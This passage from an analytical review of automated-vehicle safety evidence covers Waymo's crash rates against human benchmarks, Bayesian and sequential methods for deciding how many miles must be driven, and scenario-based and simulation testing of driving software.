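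They classed 80 crashes as reportable and another 79 as "maybe", and counted all 159. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Deciding which crashes are reportable is subjective, but including the "maybe" crashes was the cautious choice. They made up 39 of the 64, and counting only the other 25 would put the reduction at 88%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. Seven more crashes had an unknown but non-fatal degree of injury, and counting them all as injury crashes for Waymo alone would shrink that reduction to 72%.

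Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin result comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. San Francisco's 25 crashes narrow the range there to between 4% and 58% lower.

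San Francisco is also where the choice of benchmark matters most. Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo's benchmarks for injury crashes are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as Teoh and colleagues' 1.36 and 1.75. For San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is 4.6 and theirs is 1.28. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets its cars use, which in those years were roughly within the city.

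Waymo's method is better in principle, but a factor of more than three is a lot to rest on an adjustment, and over half of the 58 expected serious crashes come from San Francisco. Even with no correction for unreported injuries, however, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 48% below the IIHS benchmark of 1.28. If San Francisco is excluded, Waymo has 1 serious crash against about 25 expected, which puts its rate at least 78% below the human rate. Waymo's advantage therefore does not depend on San Francisco, although its size is uncertain.

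### Insurance claims and the mix of crashes

Insurance claims do not depend on the threshold for police reporting. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues compared third-party liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers from the same areas. Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that over 25.3 million miles there were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. Against drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the difference does not come merely from comparing new cars with old ones. With only two bodily-injury claims against about 25 expected, the confidence interval is wide, and its upper limit is about 70% below the human rate. Liability claims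 also depend partly on fault, so a car that other drivers often hit from behind will do better on claims than on crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types between automated vehicles and human drivers. This comparison does not require mileage data, so it could include every company that files federal reports. A language model sorted the written accounts into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and focused on driverless operation. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

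The mix of crash types cannot show who crashes more often, because the shares would stay the same if every type doubled. But a type that falls faster than the total makes up a smaller share, so Jang's results are consistent with the large reductions Waymo reports for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The model classified only 74% of crashes correctly by type, although its errors on single-vehicle crashes made the finding about them look weaker than it was. The federal records provided no independent check on the turning crashes.

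Jang's paper also reports that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was the striking car about 12 times for every 100 times it was the struck one. Among human drivers the two are equally common. The difference could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit anyone, or that others hit them unusually often, perhaps because they brake oddly, as is commonly suspected. Teoh and colleagues' rates per mile support the first explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often, though the second figure is based on only 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

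### Objections to the comparison

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, the company with the most to gain. Kusano and colleagues used company data for Waymo's peer-reviewed comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and outside studies of crash rates also rely on Waymo's mileage figures. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes files that let others repeat its calculations. Waymo would also need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to the human one. The written accounts in the crash reports are weaker evidence. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated vehicle did the striking, but Jang's model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, apparently because it relied on the operator's description. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but they have only the same accounts to work from.

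Empty cars are a bigger problem. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. In Jang's figures, 28% of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury, but 44% did when the automated vehicle was occupied. Raising Waymo's injury rate in that proportion would reduce its advantage from 82% to about 72%. This correction is rough, because cars with passengers drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may itself benefit the public, unless robotaxis also add traffic.

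The counting rules also leave out some crashes that a driverless car may help to cause. Waymo counts a crash only if its vehicle made contact, because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in a lane of US 101, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around it. A pickup truck fell more than 15 feet from the road. The Waymo made no contact, so the comparison excludes that crash. The same rule applies to human drivers, but the comparison misses a difference if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

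The published comparison covers only surface streets. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It won't gain many in California for now, because regulators ordered its cars off the freeways there in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports a related complaint from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Both points limit where the result applies, but they don't undermine it on the streets where Waymo operates.

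The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard a comparison with how well people could drive as equally legitimate, but it would require the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, which is not available. Whether a driverless car matches the human average is a separate question from what standard it should meet.

### Companies without a denominator

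This analysis cannot be repeated for Waymo's competitors. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes. IIHS counted 64 police-reportable driverless crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts cannot show which company was safer.

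Tesla also discloses less than Waymo about individual crashes. According to Understanding AI, it reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacts nearly everything important from its federal reports, including the account of what happened. Outside researchers therefore cannot judge the crashes as IIHS did. Tesla's safety reports have long given miles driven per crash for cars using its driver-assistance software, but that figure measures the software and the person supervising it together, so it is not a failure rate for a driverless system.

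Miles per crash is also easy to misread. The RAVE checklist gives an example in which one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

China's largest operators have driven distances comparable to Waymo's. Apollo Go announced 118 million driverless miles in February 2026. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about crashes.

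### Evidence that comes after the decision

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Its first detailed comparison with human drivers, published in 2024 and covering 7.1 million miles, showed 80% fewer injury crashes. But human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes in that distance, so even a record of no serious crashes would have been weak evidence. Firm evidence on serious injuries came only after the fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles, exposing the people around it to the risk in the meantime. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release using evidence other than crash counts, and treats the crash record as a later check.

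A new company starts again from zero, and to some extent so does an established one in a new city. Jang's paper on insurance pricing puts a number on the second problem. Insurers often estimate a city's risk as

Z × the city's own crash rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate elsewhere,

where Z is a "credibility weight" that grows towards 1 as the city's record grows. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles, Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Even in the city with the most credible record, more than half of the estimate had to come from somewhere else.

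## The case for combining driven miles with earlier evidence

The zero-failure formula requires a car to drive 275 million miles without a failure, whether or not it has already been through years of simulation, track tests and design reviews. Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers, many of them at City St George's, University of London, think this wastes evidence. They want engineers to state how confident they are in a car before it goes on the road, and then raise or lower that confidence based on its driving record.

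Bayes' rule determines the size of the change. Suppose for the moment that a car's fatality rate can only be p, the human rate, or e, a much lower rate that its developers aimed for. The chance of n clean miles is about exp(−np) at the human rate and exp(−ne) at the lower one, so a clean record raises the odds in favour of e:

odds after n clean miles = odds before × exp(n(p − e)).

For example, p might be 1.09 and e 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. An engineer who is 90% sure of the lower rate gives it odds of 9 to 1. Driving 75 million miles without a death multiplies those odds by 2.1, bringing them to 19 to 1 and the engineer's confidence to 95%.

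### What a convenient curve adds

A real car could have any failure rate, so a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a curve that spreads the engineer's belief over all possible rates. Engineers often pick a standard curve because the mathematics is easy. A flat curve, which gives every rate equal weight, again gives a requirement of 275 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, gives only 176 million. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero than the flat curve does. Switching from the flat curve to the Jeffreys prior reduces the requirement by 99 million miles without any new evidence about the car.

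Curves based on real knowledge can be more misleading. Suppose an engineer judges only that the rate is at most 0.1 with probability 0.9. An exponential curve fits that judgment and is easy to update, but it puts the probability of a rate above 1.09, the rate for human drivers, at about one in 80 billion. An engineer who had a 10% doubt about the target is now practically certain that the car beats human drivers, although it has not driven a mile. That certainty comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The choice of curve would matter little if the data included plenty of crashes, but it can decide the result when there are no deaths or only one.

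### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses an engineer's statement about the failure rate without requiring a full prior distribution. If the engineer says only that the rate is at most e with probability t, infinitely many priors fit. CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence, after n failure-free miles, that the rate is at most p. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) derived the result for automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

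For any prior, multiply the probability of each rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, its chance of producing the clean record. Call the total for rates up to p A, and the total for rates above p B. The confidence is A / (A + B), so the least favourable prior makes A as small and B as large as possible. It puts the whole of t at e, because among rates up to e that one is the least likely to give a clean record. The remaining 1 − t would add to A if it lay between e and p, so it goes above p. It goes only just above, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already. Hence, if e is below p,

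confidence that the rate is at most p = t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues proved this theorem for a record with no failures, and it shows that the two-rate example was already the worst case. For a claim stricter than e, the confidence is zero however far the car drives, because the engineer gave no reason to believe it.

The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1.09.

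| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 0.1 | Miles with no death | Miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 297 million | 1.76 billion |
| 80% | 157 million | 1.63 billion |
| 90% | 75 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |

If no deaths occur, CBI needs fewer miles than the classical test only if the engineer's prior confidence is above about 56%. Zhao and colleagues assumed a stricter target, 100 times safer than human drivers, and calculated that CBI would need 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

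The 95% also means something different in each method. In the classical method, it is how often the test would fail a car at the limit. In CBI, it is the probability that this car is within the limit, given the engineer's statement, so it is wrong if that statement is wrong.

An assessor who specifies only a few prior probabilities, rather than a full prior distribution, needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that runs only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. An assessor who specifies only three probabilities taken from that flat prior needs between 39,000 and 47,000.

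The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for confidence in a bound differs from the one for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. An engineer therefore can't assume that a single pessimistic prior makes every estimate conservative.

### What one death does

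The right-hand column of the table is much less encouraging. A death is very unlikely with a nearly perfect car, so in the least favourable prior, t moves from e down to the lowest rate that the engineer has not excluded. If that rate is zero, the death rules out the safe car, and no later driving can restore any confidence. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 75 million miles to 1.56 billion. The classical test needs 435 million miles if it permits one death in advance.

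Much of the increase comes from the floor. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² cuts the 1.56 billion to 920 million, and raising it to 10⁻¹⁰ leaves about 500 million. The floor matters more than engineers' confidence in the design, and they would have to estimate it from statistics on hardware failures.

CBI becomes extremely pessimistic when there have been many deaths. To support a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet would need 6.4 billion miles with a flat prior and 79 billion with CBI. A fleet with 43 deaths in 79 billion miles would have an observed rate one-sixteenth of the claimed rate. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI is only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. That is correct, but it means the assessor has to justify further beliefs to get a more reasonable answer. The human rate includes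 deaths regardless of blame, and Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes, so if its deaths are counted the same way, its fleet can no longer use the column for zero deaths.

### Tests that can stop early

Engineers who distrust priors have another way to deal with a death during a test. A fixed test has to start again if there are more deaths than its rules permit. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, lets the testers look at the record continuously. After k deaths in n miles, the evidence favours e over p by a factor of

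(e/p)ᵏ × exp(n(p − e)).

With no deaths, this factor is the same as the multiplier in Bayes' rule. The testers pass the car once the factor reaches an upper threshold, fail it if the factor drops to a lower one, and otherwise keep driving. If they accept roughly a 5% chance of passing a car with rate p and a 20% chance of failing one with rate e, Wald's thresholds are 16 and 0.21. At the rates used above, a car with no deaths passes after 280 million miles, and each death adds 241 million miles to the distance required. The car fails if a death occurs in the first 84 million miles.

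The sequential test therefore saves no miles when no deaths occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, with a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable system, it could be shorter than the shortest fixed test only if testers accepted about a 92% chance of failing a good system. Its advantage is that the miles driven before a death still count. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems, which compared a barely acceptable system with a clearly worse one. This shortened the test but gave up the guarantee of rejecting systems that are slightly worse than acceptable.

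### What the log leaves out

Deaths are too rare to be useful for assessing a single component, so researchers also apply CBI to logs of a component's decisions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets the car's plan go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure happened, while coarser ones record only that there was a failure.

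When a log does not record the type of each failure, taking the worst prior for the total failure rate is safe if there have been no failures, but can be badly optimistic after one. An assessor who knows that the one failure was a missed danger has to allow for the possibility that good monitors fail almost exclusively by intervening needlessly, which would make the miss very strong evidence that this monitor is not good. If the assessor has set a floor only for the total failure rate, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. With a separate floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but after about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, this takes about 10 trillion more clean decisions, a thousand times as many as the assessor would calculate from the coarse log. No real log is nearly that long, so the example shows the direction of the error better than its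 practical size. An assessor can avoid the error by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log permits and keeping the lowest confidence.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that decisions are independent, which fails for consecutive decisions on the same street. When they allowed for some doubt about this assumption, worst-case confidence in a monitor with no observed failures first rose with the length of the record, then fell and eventually approached zero. A monitor whose failures come in clusters can have very long clean stretches, so a long enough clean record starts to look like a gap between clusters. Although CBI protects against a bad choice of prior, its results still depend on having the right model of how failures occur.

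### "Proven in use"

Engineers in older industries often argue that a product is "proven in use", meaning that a long record without dangerous failures justifies using it again. Both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, allow such arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, connect these arguments to the principle that a changed system should be no worse than the existing one. They object that the standards do not specify how much an old record should count, so assessors tend to accept all of it or none.

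The formal version adds one more number, s, the engineer's confidence that the failure rate in a new setting, such as another city or software version, is no higher than in the old one. Zhao and colleagues start with 69 million clean miles in city A, just enough for 95% confidence there given their strict target and t = 0.9. If s is 1, the whole record applies to city B, and B needs no test miles. At s = 0.99, B needs another 19 million clean miles. At s = 0.8, it needs around 170 million, more than the 69 million A needed, because the engineer had 90% confidence that the car met its target in A but made no such direct statement about B. If s is no greater than 1 − t, the old record does not reduce the miles needed in the new setting.

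More miles in A do not always reduce the miles required in B either. In the worst case, the remaining doubt of 1 − s is all on the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in A and just worse than the limit in B. A very long clean record in A makes that possibility more plausible, so beyond a certain point the number of miles required in B rises again.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which they use to justify s = 0.9. They also assume 80% confidence, in each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and they want to support the claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.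 The exact figures need checking. The paper omits its proof and gives a lower bound of 0.844 on confidence after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter evidence, but the formula for a single setting gives 0.827, which the bound should not exceed.

The formal method at least makes the requirements for reusing a record explicit. The engineer has to justify t for the old setting and s for the change, and failures must be independent, with a constant rate within each setting. If only the season changes, the engineer can reasonably justify s by pointing to fewer dark, wet evenings. There is no comparably simple argument for s after a detector is retrained, because retraining can introduce new faults.

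### Who can justify t?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can justify a value for t when a system depends on learned components. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and they warn that small software changes can make old experience unrepresentative. Until such a method exists, they recommend the flat prior, which again requires 275 million miles of driving.

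Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on the parts of the car that are not learned. A simple safety subsystem that stops the car might be verifiable by conventional methods, and t could start from the fraction of similarly verified systems later found to be free of dangerous faults. They do not claim that the learned parts are perfect, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that automated-driving software cannot be expected to be free of faults. This is the best of the replies, but a subsystem that uses the same camera as the detector will also miss the woman in the dark coat. There is also hardly any driving data from which to estimate the historical fraction. Confirming from driven miles alone that an earlier car had a rate of at most 0.1 would take about 3 billion miles without a death, and no driverless fleet has driven that far.

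Another reply is that other industries already quantify expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad cite US nuclear risk assessments that used formal interviews to turn engineers' opinions into probabilities. Such methods reduce known biases and allow others to inspect the judgement. Salako and Muhammad concede that the evidence need not support a single correct value, and recommend repeating the calculation with every defensible value. For a driverless car, those values could easily include both 50% and 90%, and the required distance would then be anywhere between 75 million and 297 million miles.

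Engineers could also calculate an initial failure rate from a model of the car and its traffic. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres a second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. It takes the rates of movement between states from recordings of human driving. In the model, the car can miss a hazard, detect it late, or detect it and respond badly. If perception misses one hazard in 1,000 and planning is perfect, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours is about 0.1%. If perception is perfect but the response to hazards fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability is 1.2%.

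Popov and colleagues chose both failure levels themselves, so the comparison does not establish that planning matters more than perception. They had no data for some of the most important inputs, including how often a hazard leads to an accident after the car has noticed it, so they tried a range of values. They also acknowledge that once there is enough driving data to estimate the accident rate precisely on its own, putting the same data through the model would give a less precise answer. The model is useful in early design, but at present it cannot support a value of t such as 90%.

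Zhao and colleagues advise against using the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over, as evidence for safety decisions. Companies have recorded many disengagements, which have become rarer over time. But test drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the car improves. Even if disengagements have been falling, the latest update may have made the car worse.

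The last reply is to seek confidence in a shorter period of future operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a regulator who certifies an aircraft type does not need evidence about its whole service life. Confidence in the first six months with a small fleet is enough, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose rolling out automated vehicles in similar steps while keeping the risk acceptable. If engineers are 90% sure that a car has practically no fatal failures, and each stage is as long as all the failure-free driving before it, Salako and Muhammad's 2025 formula puts the chance of a fatal failure in the next stage at no more than about 2.6%. The figure for Littlewood and Strigini's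 ignorant observer is 50%. If the engineers were justified in being only 50% sure, the limit rises to 17%, and other road users bear the extra risk while the evidence is collected.

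## The case for test suites of driving scenarios

Most motorway driving is uneventful, and engineers learn very little from ten thousand such miles about what will happen when somebody cuts in. Supporters of scenario-based testing want engineers to list the situations that matter, put the car into each on purpose and check the outcome. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, regard proving safety by distance driven as too expensive for anything above driver assistance, and propose varying the scenarios deliberately instead. Engineers can also rerun a simulated suite on every new software version, and nobody gets hurt when the simulated car fails.

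### From a sentence to a test

Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "on a motorway, a car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car" (a cut-in). A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable parameters and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes a single value for each parameter, and it becomes a test case once engineers add the behaviour they expect from the car.

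| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 40–130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–130 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move across | 5–95 m | 15 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1.5–6 s | 3 s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0–9 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Grip of the road (1 is dry asphalt) | 0.1–1 | 0.8 |

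In the concrete scenario, the automated car approaches the other at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. Ignoring reaction time, the steady braking it needs to avoid a collision is

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap),

which is 2.3 m/s² for a gap of 15 metres. That is ordinary braking. For a gap of 5 metres the answer is 6.9 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

If engineers test every combination of ten values for each of the six parameters, they need a million tests. At 20 seconds per test, a thousand computers simulating in real time would finish in under six hours. On a single test track, at ten minutes per test, the same tests would take 19 years. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of tests by ten. With ten parameters, which is still a crude description of a road, the thousand computers would need more than six years.

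The grid is also wasteful in some places and too coarse in others. In 55 of the 100 combinations of speeds, the other car is at least as fast as the automated one, so the gap doesn't shrink unless the other car brakes. Yet the grid has no tests for gaps between 5 and 15 metres, a range over which the required braking changes threefold. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration that grids can miss scenarios more critical than any they contain.

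Pairwise testing is an alternative that needs far fewer tests. It requires each value of each parameter to occur at least once with each value of every other parameter. Any two parameters have 100 combinations of values, so the suite needs at least 100 tests, and a known construction covers all six parameters with 121. This suite will miss many failures that need three conditions at once. For example, a car might fail only when a short gap, a slippery road and hard braking ahead coincide. There are 20 ways to choose three parameters out of six, each with 1,000 combinations of values, for a total of 20,000. One test contains 20 of these combinations, so 121 tests contain at most 2,420, or 12%.

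Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but lack a way to determine meaningful coverage. Eight years later, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) still describes the adequacy of coverage as an active research area. In *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen and Baidu recommend dividing the parameters into equivalence classes. A few tests then represent each class, on the assumption that the car behaves much the same throughout it.

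### PEGASUS and ISO 34502

PEGASUS, a research project partly funded by the German government, turned these ideas into a working method. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), engineers derive logical scenarios from expert knowledge and recorded traffic, define how the car should behave in them, and store both in a database. The database describes every scenario in six layers: the road's layout and surface, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, road users and their movements, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* calls this the most widely adopted structured model of an ODD for scenario testing. In the crossing example, the woman belongs to the fourth layer and the dusk to the fifth, but the colour of her coat is included only if someone thinks to add it.

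Scenario lists depend less on imagination when they draw on recorded traffic. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (2022) looks for cut-ins in field recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracts concrete scenarios from motorway data to suit UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, derives its scenarios from risks. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) trace the standard to joint work by Japanese manufacturers and describe its method. It covers disturbances to perception (such as reflected light), disturbances from other traffic, and disturbances to control of the vehicle (such as strong wind). For traffic on motorways, the standard combines three types of road (main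 roadway, merge zone and departure zone) with two actions by the automated car (keeping or changing lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up behind or slowing down ahead). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios, of which the cut-in above is number 1. Reimann and colleagues wrote the scenarios as logical formulas, so that a program can find them in driving logs, and proposed an extension to the list. Their formulas detected nearly all the traffic disturbances in one dataset.

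The method is meant to address the UN regulators' standard that automated vehicles should cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" injury crashes. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) shows how to derive the foreseeable range of each parameter within a given category of scenario, but leaves identifying all the categories to future work. ISO's task is easier than most because its standard covers only limited-access highways, where road users can do relatively few things. The standard also excludes misuse and the interface between car and driver. Nobody has an equally compact list of scenarios for city streets.

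### Fourteen competencies and 3,500 laps

Liu and colleagues have also designed a third-party assessment of automated cars in city driving. Its first half resembles a driving test and covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a cut-in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The crash types these cover account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the Michigan county around the test site. For the cut-in, they used two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed, and took their natural distribution from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They graded each combination by the braking it requires, and a high-risk case needs harder braking than 99% of the recorded human responses. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable collisions and sampled the riskier cases more densely, which produced 36 tests. The car drives each test three times and fails the competency if it collides even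 once.

A car that passes every case is considered to have the competency at a stated confidence level, which is 95% in this study. The calculation assumes that passing one case makes success likely in a neighbourhood of similar cases, and that this neighbourhood is smaller for harder cases. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure inside the neighbourhood to zero. The 95% therefore measures how much of the parameter space the tests cover, and is evidence about the car only if that assumption holds.

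In simulation, Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, passed 6 of the test's 14 competencies. It avoided a collision in every cut-in, though in 81% of runs it reacted more cautiously than the normal range. It hit nobody in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but collided in 79% of the runs in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

The second half of the assessment puts the system into continuous simulated traffic, in which other drivers make dangerous moves more often than real drivers do, and corrects the crash count for the difference. Over about 3,500 laps, the estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had listed in advance. At a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the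 two were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

These tests bypassed perception and gave the software the true position of every object. The pedestrian collisions therefore came from failures in prediction, planning or control, and missed detections would add to them. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate should not be treated as the industry's.

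On a physical track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, using a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten tests, five with a car turning left and five with a child crossing. This shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, but passing ten out of ten random trials would rule out only failure rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. The results were first published in May 2025, so they concern old software.

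### Test data for a detector

A pedestrian detector can have its own test suite, made of images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A single score for the whole collection doesn't show the conditions in which the detector misses people, so engineers divide the data into slices. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pedestrians and labels for four kinds of lighting, four distances and three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). It has 48 slices, with an average of 208 pedestrians in each. But the most important slice often has the least data. The slice for distant, half-hidden pedestrians at dusk might contain only 20. If the detector misses five of them, its miss rate there is 25%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 49%.

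*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) combines several measures of data quality to find such gaps. One of them, k-projection coverage, is the counterpart of pairwise testing. With k = 2, it checks whether the collection contains every pair of conditions, such as dusk with half-hidden, and it can suggest images to add. Some suggestions need checking, such as the paper's example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow.

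Engineers can also add noise, blur or fog to existing images, which normally leaves the labels valid. Or they can render new images in a simulator, provided the rendering is realistic enough. When Sahu and Carlan enlarged the test data for a stop-sign recogniser, its measured performance fell. They count this as success, because good test data should expose weaknesses. The lower score shows that the new images are harder, but they may be no more like what the car will meet on the road than the original images were.

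For a few years, researchers hoped to measure coverage inside the network itself, much as software testers measure the share of a program's code that their tests run. DeepXplore (2017) measured the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activated beyond a threshold. DeepTest (2018) applied this neuron coverage to steering networks. It added rain, fog and rotation to road images and looked for cases where the steering angle changed although the road had not. Both tools found many errors, but this did not show that higher coverage was the reason. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets built to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained less natural-looking images. Sahu and Carlan still use neuron activation, but as one of several measures. Neuron coverage is a poor substitute for coverage of the ODD, because daytime images alone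 can activate all of a network's neurons, leaving its behavior on a wet street at dusk untested.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

End-to-end networks need tests of driving as well as detection, and these tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing, a network plans a path from a recorded scene and a program scores the plan, which has no effect on the next recorded scene. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the plan and generates the next view from the car's new position. Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) regards their scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

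The oldest open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant correlation between this distance and closed-loop driving scores across seven methods (−0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement because smaller distances are better). NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or fail to make progress. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive was 0.90.

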